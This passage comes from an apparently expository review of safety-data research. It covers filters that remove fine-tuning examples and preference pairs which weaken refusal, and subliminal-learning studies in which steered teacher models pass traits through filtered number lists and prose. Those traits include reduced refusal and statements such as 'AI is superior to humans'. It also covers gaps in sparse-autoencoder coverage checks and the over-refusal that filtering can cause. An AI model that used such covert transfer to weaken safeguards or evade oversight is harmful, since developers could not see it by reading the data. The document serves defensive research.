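LARF did about 9 points worse on Phi-3, and 3 to 4 points worse on Qwen3 and Gemma 2, when it used scores computed on another model instead of the model's own. On Gemma 3, it did better with the other model's scores. It still beat random removal on all four models, so scores remain largely useful when transferred between models, but the developer can't predict how useful. The filter that averages three models did best throughout. Over both datasets and both safety tests, attack success averaged 48 per cent with no removal, 42 per cent with random removal and 15 per cent with this filter.

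It's less clear whether the subspaces or the extra models produced the gain. Wu and colleagues report that attack success rose considerably when they replaced the subspaces with average vectors. But the figures for that version are identical to those for LARF with another model's scores, so the experiment probably changed the number of scoring models as well as the kind of score. On another test, adding a fourth scoring model lowered attack success only from 13.38 to 13.08 per cent.

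GPT-4o judged usefulness by comparing each trained model's answers with the original model's. Random removal lowered the trained models' win rates by 1.6 or 1.7 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset, while the new filter lowered them by 0.4 or 0.5. These results are surprisingly uniform, since separate training runs usually vary more. When Gemini 3.1 Pro instead judged the safety and usefulness of two of the models, the safety gains remained, but random removal gave the higher win rate in two of four comparisons. On programming and mathematics data, models trained after filtering scored slightly higher on the relevant tests than those trained after random removal. There is reasonable evidence that filtering does little harm to ordinary abilities, but only weak evidence that it preserves them better than random removal does.

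The amount to remove is also arbitrary. On Alpaca, the risk scores average 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.018, and the cutoff for the top 20 per cent is 0.047, almost exactly what a normal distribution would give, so there is no sign in these figures of a separate group of dangerous examples. In another experiment, removing 80 per cent of the data instead of 10 per cent lowered attack success on Phi-3 from 38.2 to 8.4 per cent. The same increase in random removal also lowered it, from 73.4 to 46.8 per cent, because the model had less fine-tuning.

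Wu and colleagues also tried keeping every example and excluding only the risky parts of each answer from training. They scored short spans of text by how much each one raised the risk above that of the words before it, then stopped the model from learning the top 20 per cent. This lowered attack success by about as much as removing whole examples. But the excluded spans are hard to explain, so a developer inspecting them would have no way to tell which exclusions were mistakes. In an answer listing the partners of an investment firm, for example, the excluded spans included several surnames and the word "partners".

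### Removing misleading preference pairs

The filters described so far score answers that a chat model will imitate. SAFER scores a reward model's preference pairs instead. Shi and colleagues first trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, most of them about safety. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward model's activations. For each feature, they added up its strength over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

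s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A positive s means that the feature is more active in responses that annotators preferred. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating.

To score a single pair, let Φ be the total strength of the safe features in a response minus that of the unsafe features, and T the number of tokens. Then

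pair score = Φ(chosen)/T(chosen) − Φ(rejected)/T(rejected).

If the chosen response has a Φ of 6 over 20 tokens and the rejected one has a Φ of −6 over 30 tokens, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A low or negative score suggests the annotator preferred the less safe response.

Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 2 to 10 per cent of pairs and trained new reward models. Removing 4 per cent gave the best results. The table gives percentage accuracy on the safety and chat parts of the RewardBench test.

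| Pairs removed | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| Random 4% | 92.97 | 91.06 | 94.32 | 92.74 |
| 4% by SAFER | 94.20 | 90.77 | 96.46 | 90.86 |

As a text-based comparison, the team used GPT-4o mini to score the pairs for the smaller model. After they removed the worst 4 per cent, safety accuracy was 92.57 per cent, about the same as with no removal.

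SAFER's improvement over no removal is small. Based on the reported percentages, the safety test appears to have about 740 pairs, so the 1.9-point gain on the smaller model is about 14 pairs. That model's safety accuracy ranged from about 91 to 94.5 per cent when the layer, the number of features, or the size or sparsity of the SAE was changed, a wider range than the improvement. The paper also gives two results for removing 8 per cent of pairs with the 3B model, 95.95 and 94.83, and the lower one is no better than removing nothing.

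Deliberately corrupting some of the highest-scoring pairs had a much larger effect. It damaged the reward model's safety judgments far more than corrupting random pairs did, and left its chat accuracy almost unchanged. The scores therefore identify pairs that strongly influence safety. The gain from removal may be small because the original data contained few misleading pairs.

### What a text-based judge misses

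The most direct comparison with a text-based judge tests a filter based on gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model's weights. Reddy and colleagues computed a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, and for 43,469 unsafe answers from another collection. They removed the 20 per cent of Tulu examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers. For comparison, they had Qwen3-8B rate the safety of every Tulu example from 0 to 5 using a detailed guideline, and removed the 20 per cent rated least safe.

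They trained three small models on each version and attacked them with harmful requests followed by strings optimised to prevent refusals. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Model trained | All data | Text-based judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

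The judge's filter did little better than no filtering, while the gradient filter helped all three models. All the gradients came from Qwen3-0.6B, so the gradient scores also worked for other model families. Over-refusal and performance in general knowledge, programming, mathematics and medicine mostly stayed close to the levels of models trained on all the data.

The judge looked for unsafe content, such as financial advice without a warning. None of these teams asked a judge to predict which harmless answers would make a model more compliant. A judge asked to do this, perhaps after seeing examples of such answers, might close part of the gap.

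It might be hard to write those instructions, because the filters flag different kinds of examples as dangerous. Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to remove simple programming tasks, arithmetic word problems, and answers containing Python errors. The removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in 6 of 11 major parts of Tulu 3, whereas LARF and the compliance score tend to remove long answers. The datasets differ, so both patterns could be real. Reddy and colleagues call their patterns suggestive and don't claim that these features cause the damage.

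Projections take much less compute than gradients. *Concept Influence* (2026) found them competitive when the training data and the behaviour under test belong to similar domains, but gradients worked better when the domains differ greatly. One such case is training on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

A projection also detects only the trait that its direction represents. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two ways of writing training text that teaches a model a false fact. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds of text on all seven facts tested. For evil and callousness, the difference was reversed on three facts each. *Knowingly Wrong* warns that this kind of screening can't flag a problem that nobody anticipated. SAFER has a similar limit if its dictionary lacks a feature for some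 kind of harm.

### What removal costs

A filter that flags compliance can remove the answers that make a model helpful. The high-risk examples that Wu and colleagues show include a list of signs that a partner is cheating and a list of quotations about wisdom and patience. Their low-risk examples include several answers that disclaim having dreams or opinions on the grounds that they come from a computer. Removing answers like the lists while keeping the disclaimers could teach a model to hold back unnecessarily.

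Legitimate answers about sensitive subjects are particularly at risk of being removed. The harmful answers that define LARF's score include personal financial advice and political campaigning, so a bank's training data might score high because of its subject alone. The accuracy tests on medical research questions don't rule this out, since few of those questions resemble harmful requests. A better test would filter data from a field such as toxicology or computer security, where good answers often look dangerous, and check whether a model trained on the remaining data could still give them.

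SAFER can make the same mistake with preference pairs. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen response gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning anybody. In Shi and colleagues' illustration of a feature for avoiding harmful stereotypes, this pair scores −1.39. Filtering out such pairs would discard useful corrections to over-refusal. The error isn't universal, since a similar pair about a video game scores 2.66 on another feature, but the paper doesn't report how often the filtered reward models prefer a needless refusal.

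The results for LARF and both filters named DataShield also omit over-refusal. This matters most for the lowest attack success rates. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest compliance scores reduced the attack success rate from 11 to 0.75 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe the trained model as safer than the original, but a model that had become more reluctant to answer any request would produce the same figure.

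## Do data from a steered model carry hidden traces of the steering?

A developer can read the training data a steered model writes and delete anything unsuitable, but can't see slight shifts in the model's word choices. Most of the evidence that a student model trained on the text can learn from these shifts comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from another model's output that is unrelated to the trait.

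### A preference for cats, learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues posted the standard experiment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. The copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The researchers acknowledge as a limit that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

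Number lists can contain indirect references to an animal, so later researchers have tightened the filter. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write lists of numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rejected any list with a possible reference to cats, such as a 9 for their nine lives or 99, 97, 116, the character codes that spell "cat". They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The model named the cat in 2.0 per cent of its answers before training and in 67.7 per cent afterwards, averaged over six runs (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 86).

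Training on any list of numbers might change a model's preferences, so these experiments need a control student, which learns from numbers written by a teacher with no added trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared control students with students of biased teachers, using five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The probability that a student would answer with the target animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points after training on the biased teachers' numbers and 0.03 points after training on the control numbers. With the biased teachers' numbers, the change ranged from a rise of 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B to a slight fall for Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the teachers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the average rise was 3.3 points, mostly because of Gemma 3 4B.

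### Replacing the instruction with a steering vector

These experiments used an instruction to give the teacher its trait. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, used a steering vector instead. For each trait, they adjusted a vector until adding it to the teacher's activations made the target answer, such as "owl", as likely as possible. They then added the vector while the teacher wrote lists of numbers, using the greatest strength that still produced proper lists. Finally, they trained students on 10,000 filtered lists.

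The experiments covered nine animals on Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, with four random seeds for each animal. Students trained on data from steered teachers named the target animal more often on all four models. Instructing the teacher instead of steering it had a clear effect only on Qwen. Even with steering, an animal that transferred strongly with one seed could fail to transfer with another.

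Morgulis and Hewitt also tried eight whole statements, including "AI is superior to humans", "You should rob a store" and a claim that self-harm is an acceptable way to cope. After training on the steered teachers' numbers, students gave these statements a higher probability than control students did. Instructing the teachers instead of steering them did not have this effect. The probabilities were still low, so the students would rarely write the statements. Morgulis and Hewitt suggest that the students' safety training kept the probabilities low, but they did not test this by comparing students with and without such training.

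The students' activations show the steering more directly. Morgulis and Hewitt subtracted the original model's activations from the student's on the same prompts, averaged the differences, and found that the student had shifted in the direction of the teacher's steering vector. When they subtracted the vector in the teacher instead of adding it, the student generally shifted the opposite way. When they steered a later group of layers in the teacher, the student's shift matched the vector most closely in later layers too. The lists of numbers therefore contained information about the direction of the steering and the layers where it was applied.

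### Removing and adding the vector

Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction works in much the same way as a steering vector. They define the teacher's vector as the average change that the instruction makes to the activations:

v_teacher = average of [h(trait instruction + prompt) − h(neutral instruction + prompt)].

The student's vector is the average change made by training, with a neutral instruction in both cases:

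v_student = average of [h_student(prompt) − h_original(prompt)].

The two pointed in similar directions. Blank and colleagues tested whether they cause the transfer by removing each one where it should be necessary for the transfer and adding it where it should be enough to produce it.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the instruction, but remove the teacher's vector while it writes | Students hardly acquire the trait |
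| Drop the instruction and add the teacher's vector while it writes | Students acquire the trait |
| Remove the student's vector after training | More than half of the trait disappears |
| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The model shows the trait |

They got similar results when the teacher wrote code, and when a teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrased Alpaca's everyday instructions and answers. The paraphrases are most relevant here because, like safety data, they are ordinary prose.

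The tests leave some of the effect unexplained. On Qwen, adding the student's vector produced only part of the preference for cats, and removing the vector did not eliminate it. Blank and colleagues also chose the layer and strength separately for each test. A single direction can account for most of the trait, but the best direction differed somewhat from test to test.

Blank and colleagues then steered teachers with random vectors and with randomly chosen SAE features. The students learned these too. Within 1,000 training steps, the cosine between the shift in their activations and the teacher's vector had passed 0.5, and they predicted new steered lists better than the original model could. No recognisable trait appeared, because a random vector has no particular meaning. So if a language model has mislabelled an SAE feature, the student may learn the feature's actual direction rather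 than the one the developer intended.

The vector's effect on the original model also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B, how well a vector steered the model correlated at 0.75 with how strongly students acquired the preference. Steering failed for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

### How filtered text can still carry the vector

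A steering vector changes the probability of every token, including tokens unrelated to the trait. A filter removes texts in which the trait is visible but leaves the other changes in the remaining texts. A small invented example shows how a student model can infer the vector from those changes.

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's vector, then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose the activation is (0, 10), and the token vectors are (0.3, 1) for "417", (−0.1, 1) for "582" and (2, 0) for "cat". "417" and "582" both score 10, so they are equally likely. "Cat" scores 0 and has almost no chance of being chosen.

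Now the developer adds the steering vector (1, 0). "Cat" rises to 2, still far too low to appear. "417" rises to 10.3 and "582" falls to 9.9, so the teacher writes "417" about 60 per cent of the time. Each list looks random, and no filter for cats would remove any of them.

The student begins with equal probabilities and trains on data in which "417" has a 60 per cent share. Training pushes its activation in the direction

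Σ (share in the data − student's probability) × token vector,

which here is 0.1 × (0.3, 1) − 0.1 × (−0.1, 1) = (0.04, 0). This is the direction of the steering vector. If the shift persists when a user asks about animals, it also raises the score of "cat".

This works only if the student has the same token vectors as the steered model. Suppose that in another model the vectors for "417" and "582" differ by (0, 0.4) instead of (0.4, 0). Training on the same data still teaches that model to write "417" more often, but it moves the activation by (0, 0.04), which leaves the score of "cat" unchanged.

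Real models are steered at earlier layers and have many more dimensions, but Blank and colleagues found signs of the same process in them. When they added the cat vector to the original model at a single token position, its average loss on the cat-loving teacher's numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682. With the instruction in the prompt instead, the loss would be about 0.586, so the vector gave about a third of the improvement that the instruction would. The difference between the gradients from the cat-loving teacher's numbers and those from neutral numbers also pointed weakly but consistently along the teacher's vector. Blank and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

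Their transfer tests between models fit the account better. Each student in the table trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher.

| Teacher | Student | Named the cat before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7 | 2.9 |
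| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The preference passed only between copies of the same model. It did not pass between models of different sizes in the same family, even though they had the same developer and a similar design.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between numbers and animals is accidental. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and any model that had read about cats could learn from that. Alternatively, the link could come from chance features of one model's weights. To tell these apart, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to each weight matrix W:

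W + σ · std(W) · ε,

where std(W) is the spread of the matrix's own weights, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and σ was 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. The teacher and the student were copies of the same noisy model. Noise should blur associations that the model learned from text, but it should also create new accidental ones. Over ten seeds, transfer became 1.9 times as strong on Gemma and 1.3 times as strong on Llama.

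This supports the accidental explanation, though noise may also make a model's preferences easier to change by weakening what it learned earlier. Hadley and Gultepe ran only one version of the test and do not claim it proves the cause. Giving the teacher and the student different noise would be a more decisive test, because accidental links they don't share should not help the student.

### Do instructed teachers pass on a vector too?

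Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about teachers that get their trait from an instruction. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, with similarity peaking sharply at the layer where the vector was added. Students of instructed teachers showed no such peak, though they acquired the preference at least as well.

This may be partly because the two teams compared their students against different vectors. Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction changed the teacher's activations on number prompts. Hadley and Gultepe took the activation for "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average over 55 animals. An instruction to love cats might shift activations in a consistent direction that differs from the model's representation of cats as a subject.

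A second test by Hadley and Gultepe avoids this problem. They froze the model and trained only a single vector on the numbers, without specifying its direction. This transferred the preference even better than LoRA did when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but failed when they came from an instructed one. Morgulis and Hewitt likewise could not recover a vector from instructed teachers' data in preliminary experiments.

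Both sides could be right. An instruction changes the attention patterns and the activations at every layer. One direction among those changes may be necessary for transfer but not enough to reproduce the rest. A vector trained at one layer could then fail to fit the data, even though removing the necessary direction from the teacher would prevent transfer. Running Blank and colleagues' removal test on the models that Hadley and Gultepe used would help settle this. All three teams found that students trained on data from steered teachers learn the vector, so that case is not in dispute.

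### Does transfer depend on LoRA or the optimiser?

Some results suggest that subliminal learning occurs only under particular training settings. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 9 per cent of answers. After training on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the preferences they tested.

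The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained these students with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. When they removed that prompt for the test, the rank-32 student named the wolf in only 13 per cent of answers. Switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, so the preference apparently depended on text that appeared in every training example. This dependence may offer little protection for safety data, because developers often train and deploy a chat model with the same template and similar system prompts.

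Blank and colleagues also found no transfer from instructed teachers under full fine-tuning. In their tests, transfer depended on the optimiser too. The trait transferred with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similar loss. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a few LoRA weights with very large gradients account for most of the change. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so weights with small but consistent gradients change too. When they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave the rest a common scale, the trait also transferred with gradient descent.

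Morgulis and Hewitt dispute both conditions. With steered teachers, they got transfer on all four models under full fine-tuning and under plain gradient descent, although gradient descent required a search over learning rates. They also cite later tests that tuned the learning rate and the amount of data for each LoRA rank and found transfer at every rank. The rise and fall that Nief and colleagues observed may therefore come from using the same settings at every rank.

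Part of the disagreement comes from how strong the trait is in the data. Blank and colleagues themselves found that when the teacher was steered, students learned the steering vectors under full fine-tuning, though less strongly than with LoRA. Instructed teachers seem to leave a weaker trace, which is easier to miss. Results from instructed teachers also conflict on the same model, Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe, who used three times as many examples and tuned the settings for the model, saw preferences rise to almost 100 per cent. A developer who trains on steered text can't count on full fine-tuning or a different optimiser to remove the risk.

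### A test that measures refusal

None of these experiments used refusal data, and nearly all measured preferences or styles. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) come closer to safety training in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B away from refusing, had them answer up to 1,000 harmless requests, and trained copies of the original models on the answers. They also trained a control student on the unsteered model's answers to the same requests. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model answered. It omits the weakest of the five steering strengths, which hardly changed the teachers.

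| Steering | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Mild | 23 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| Moderate | 59 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Strong | 83 | 41 | 94 | 25 |
| Strongest | 92 | 60 | 97 | 33 |

With the strongest steering, the Qwen student acquired 61 per cent of the increase in its teacher's attack success rate ((60 − 6)/(92 − 4)), and the Llama student acquired 32 per cent. The students' differences from their controls are far too large to come from the choice of test requests, but König and colleagues trained only one student for each setting. With mild steering, neither student differs clearly from its control.

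Training on harmless requests and answers made the students much less safe, but it is less certain that they learned from anything hidden. König and colleagues discarded repetitive and failed answers but did not filter for tone. A model steered away from refusal may answer harmless requests more eagerly or leave out its usual warnings, and students could copy that from the visible text. Zhang and colleagues' filtering experiments suggest that harmless but very compliant answers can weaken refusal in this way. König and colleagues also did not test a teacher steered by a random vector of the same size, so steering the teacher in any direction might have caused some of the damage.

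Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers unsafe by fine-tuning instead of steering. They fine-tuned the teachers to give harmful responses in one area, such as medical advice, and then used them to train students on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned too. The prompts affected how misaligned they became, but the teacher determined where the misalignment was strongest. Students whose teacher gave bad advice were most affected when giving advice, even on other subjects. If steered teachers behave similarly, testing a student only on the subjects in its training data could miss the main effect.

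### A student that starts from the same model

The risk for safety data depends on how the developer uses the steered text, and is probably greatest when a copy of the steered model is trained to imitate it. Suppose a developer wants warmer refusals, steers a model towards warmth, and fine-tunes the original model on the refusals it produces. The experiments with steered teachers suggest that the student will learn the vector as well as the wording. That could be useful if the vector represented only warmth, but Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering vectors for other traits can overlap with the directions that govern refusal. The student might therefore become easier to jailbreak, even if its training data contained only polite refusals. This is an inference, since König and colleagues steered refusal itself and trained on answers to harmless requests.

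The risk should be much smaller if the student is a different size from the teacher, because the preference for cats passed poorly from Qwen2.5-7B to its relatives. The risk may remain when the teacher and student are separate fine-tuned versions of one model. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B each helped predict the other version's number lists, though not as well as its prose, but they did not train one version on the other's text.

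Safety examples are also usually mixed with other training data, whereas these students trained only on the biased teacher's data. The other data could dilute the vector's effect, but the experiments don't measure how much. The Qwen Team's refusal data avoid the problem of hidden steering traces because no steered model wrote them.

### A classifier from another family

Deshpande and colleagues steered OLMo-2 and used the text it generated to train a Mistral detector. Mistral has different weights and was trained to judge responses instead of writing them, so it is unlikely to acquire OLMo-2's steering vector from accidental patterns in the text.

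Using another model family does not stop the classifier from learning the patterns as a shortcut, just as it might learn OLMo-2's phrasing. In the invented example, the second model failed to connect "417" with cats, but it still learned that "417" was more common. That difference in frequency alone would help a classifier pick out the steered texts, whatever the number means inside the teacher.

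Some of those patterns may also carry meaning. Jürß and Liò (2026) observed in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that different teachers seem to express the same bias through different vocabulary, even in data that doesn't explicitly refer to it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports that, under some conditions, normal-looking text can transfer positive sentiment about places and public figures between model families. Results from lists of numbers may therefore understate what prose can transmit to an unrelated model. Training an OLMo-2 detector and a Mistral detector on the same steered responses would show whether sharing the teacher's weights affects classification.

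### Steered text as an example to avoid

Steered text can also be the rejected response in a preference pair, or the low-reward answer in reinforcement learning, as in the Qwen Team's work on repetition. Training then makes the text less likely, so any hidden trace should push the student away from the steering vector. In the invented example, making "417" less common moves the activation in the direction (−1, 0), which lowers the score of "cat". Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments with subtracted vectors show that data can shift a student in the negative direction, but their students were still trained to imitate the text. There seems to be no published test of the hidden effects of using steered text as a rejected example.

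If the inference is right, the trace would often help, because the developer wants the student to move away from the fault. But it could do harm if the vector also represents something else. In the stalking example, the vector may represent compliance in general. Pushing a student away from it would then make the student less willing to help stalkers, and perhaps also less willing to help a woman find a tracking device in her car. Developers could not see this problem by reading the data, since every rejected response would in fact be harmful.

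The source of the preferred response also matters. If an unsteered model writes it, steering is one consistent difference between the two responses in every pair, and training will reinforce that difference. If the same vector shapes both responses, much of its effect should cancel out. A developer could test this by training one student on steered rejected responses and another on equally harmful ones written by people, then comparing how often the students over-refuse and how far they shift along the vector.

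## What do a model's own features fail to see?

Developers can avoid hidden traces of steering by using features only to choose topics, but they then write new examples only for the harms on their list of missing features. A harm can be left off that list for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is.

Suppose a man who is secretly tracking his wife through the family's location-sharing app asks a chatbot how to keep seeing her location without the app reminding her that she is sharing it. A developer would want a training example that teaches the model to refuse. Looking for missing features can produce one only if the guiding model represents this misuse, the SAE learns a feature for it, the feature's label describes it, the relevance judge accepts that label, and the anchor set activates the feature.

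### Five places where the request can get lost

The request resembles a phone support question. The guiding model may have nearly the same activations for it as for a question from a father whose daughter has agreed to share her location. If nothing in the activations separates covert use from agreed use, no SAE can find a feature for the difference. The model may also compute the distinction only over several layers, while the SAE that Li and colleagues use takes activations from just one. They acknowledge that complex reasoning is hard to capture for this reason.

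Even if the model does separate the two uses, the SAE may not learn a feature for the difference. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and a feature for a rare pattern reduces the total error very little. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 113 million tokens, so a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 113 times. A feature must also be among the 20 strongest at some token to count as active, and the husband's words may activate features for phones, maps and marriage more strongly than the one that separates the two uses.

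GPT-4o mini then labels the feature from only ten passages of at most 32 tokens each. If eight of them come from ordinary questions, the label will probably be something like "sharing a location with family". A label can leave out a minority of the passages. For the feature for cheating in exams, two of the ten passages were about several users editing the same content at once, and the summary doesn't mention them. This did no damage because most of the other passages were about cheating, but if the proportions had been reversed, the label would have hidden the harmful use. The later check of the label uses the same passages, so it can't reveal a use that they don't show.

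A relevance judge given the label "sharing a location with family" would have good reason to answer "No". Li and colleagues had two graduate-level annotators review a random sample of the features that their judge, GPT-4o mini, had accepted for toxicity detection. Both annotators confirmed 84 per cent as relevant and both rejected 5 per cent, while the other 11 per cent were unclear or in dispute. But they reviewed no rejected features, so the audit can't show how many relevant ones the judge rejected. Even a low error rate could matter in a dictionary of 65,536 features. If the judge rejected 60,000 of them and was wrong about one in 500, the developer would lose 120 relevant features, compared with 214 on the whole list of missing features for this task.

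Finally, Li and colleagues list a feature as missing only if some text in the anchor set activates it. For toxicity, that set had 8,637 examples. If one text in 10,000 concerned covert use of a location app, a random sample of 8,637 would contain no such text about 42 per cent of the time. *Qwen-Scope* does not require this, because its target list includes every feature whose label the judge rates highly enough. It still needs some text that activates each feature, because the label is written from that text.

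A feature that gets through all this can still drop off the list if a harmless example activates it. *Qwen-Scope* includes harmless requests in its seed set and counts a feature as covered if it activates even once anywhere in that set. A harmless question about finding friends at a festival could therefore mark the location-sharing feature as covered, even though no example teaches the model to refuse the husband's request.

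### How coverage can reach 100 per cent with harms missing

Each team uses a single SAE to list the gaps, accept new examples and measure coverage, so the final score is partly circular. Suppose there are ten kinds of unsafe request, and the SAE has features for seven of them. The developer writes examples for all seven, checks that each example activates its feature, and gets a coverage of 100 per cent. The other three kinds have no examples, but the score omits them because the SAE has no features for them.

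Now suppose another developer samples requests at random and happens to include five of the seven kinds with features and all three without.

| Dataset | Kinds with a feature | Kinds without a feature | Reported coverage | Kinds actually covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-targeted | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 100% | 7 of 10 |
| Random | 5 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 71% | 8 of 10 |

The random dataset covers more kinds of harm but scores lower. Writing more examples for the seven listed kinds wouldn't reduce the gap in the first dataset. Random sampling won't usually do this well on rare harms, but the developer can't tell from the coverage figure alone whether it has. The 99.74 per cent coverage in *Qwen-Scope* therefore shows that the procedure reached nearly everything on its own list, but not whether the data covers harms outside it.

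Li and colleagues drew their anchor set from HH-RLHF, which was also one of the six datasets they used to train the SAE. A subject missing from HH-RLHF is therefore less likely to have a feature, and even if it has one, the subject can't appear in the anchor set.

The trained models' test results avoid this circularity because real users wrote the queries in ToxicChat, and nobody used the SAE to choose the test prompts from WildJailbreak. Any improvement the new data produce on those tests is therefore real, even if the dictionary lacks some features. But a test can reveal a missing harm only if it contains that harm. ToxicChat has about 209 toxic queries, so a harm that makes up one in 1,000 toxic queries would probably not appear among them.

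### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers can test how much an SAE discards by comparing two probes, which are simple classifiers. The baseline probe is usually logistic regression on the model's original activations, and the SAE probe applies the same method to the SAE's feature strengths.

A classifier can do worse on SAE codes than on the original activations, as a small example shows. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for location sharing and the second for secrecy. The father's question has the activation (5, 1) and the husband's has (5, 2). The SAE has a feature for each direction but keeps only the strongest, so both requests get the code (5, 0). Logistic regression on the original activations can separate the requests by the second number, but no classifier can separate them by their identical codes, even though the SAE has a feature for secrecy. Real SAEs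 keep more features per token, but their input activations also have thousands of dimensions.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE probes with logistic regression on 113 datasets under four difficult conditions: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes did worse on average in all four. Safety data often have the same problems, since violations are rare and annotators disagree about them.

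Results on safety tasks alone have been better. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report that classifiers using SAE features beat those using the model's hidden states or simple word counts. The SAE classifiers had a macro F1 (the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall) above 0.8. Both findings can be true, because an average over 113 datasets can hide some on which SAE features do well. Results also depend on how researchers combine feature strengths across a text, which Gallifant and colleagues varied. But a good average score is weak evidence of coverage, since a classifier can detect most toxic text from a few common features even if the dictionary has no feature for a rare harm.

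An SAE's design also affects which concepts it finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each design builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and tests several designs on concepts that break those assumptions. Some of these concepts occupied different numbers of dimensions, and others could not be separated from the rest by a flat boundary. The SAEs recovered different concepts, and a new design, SpaDE, found some that the others missed. Two developers who fit different SAEs to the same model could therefore find different gaps in the same dataset.

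A larger dictionary won't necessarily fill these gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that, besides adding concepts that smaller SAEs lack, larger ones may learn narrower or combined concepts that let them describe an activation with fewer active features. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for following a person, and a larger one splits it into following on foot, by car and in a crowd. A dataset with one example about following someone on foot covers the small SAE's only feature for following, but just one of the larger SAE's three. The larger SAE gives the developer two more subjects to write about, but neither involves the location app.

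What an SAE captures also depends on its training data and layer. Li and colleagues trained theirs on user queries and a chat model's activations. The Qwen Team used its own pretraining data and, for Qwen3-8B, the version of the model before chat training. Each SAE probably favours what was common in the text and activations it was trained on, so distinctions that a model learns only during chat training may be harder to find with the Qwen3-8B SAE. Li and colleagues also report that using an SAE at layer 16 rather than layer 24 improved their toxicity classifier by 3.46 points, almost as much as their method's lead over the best rival dataset.

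### Do another model's features find more?

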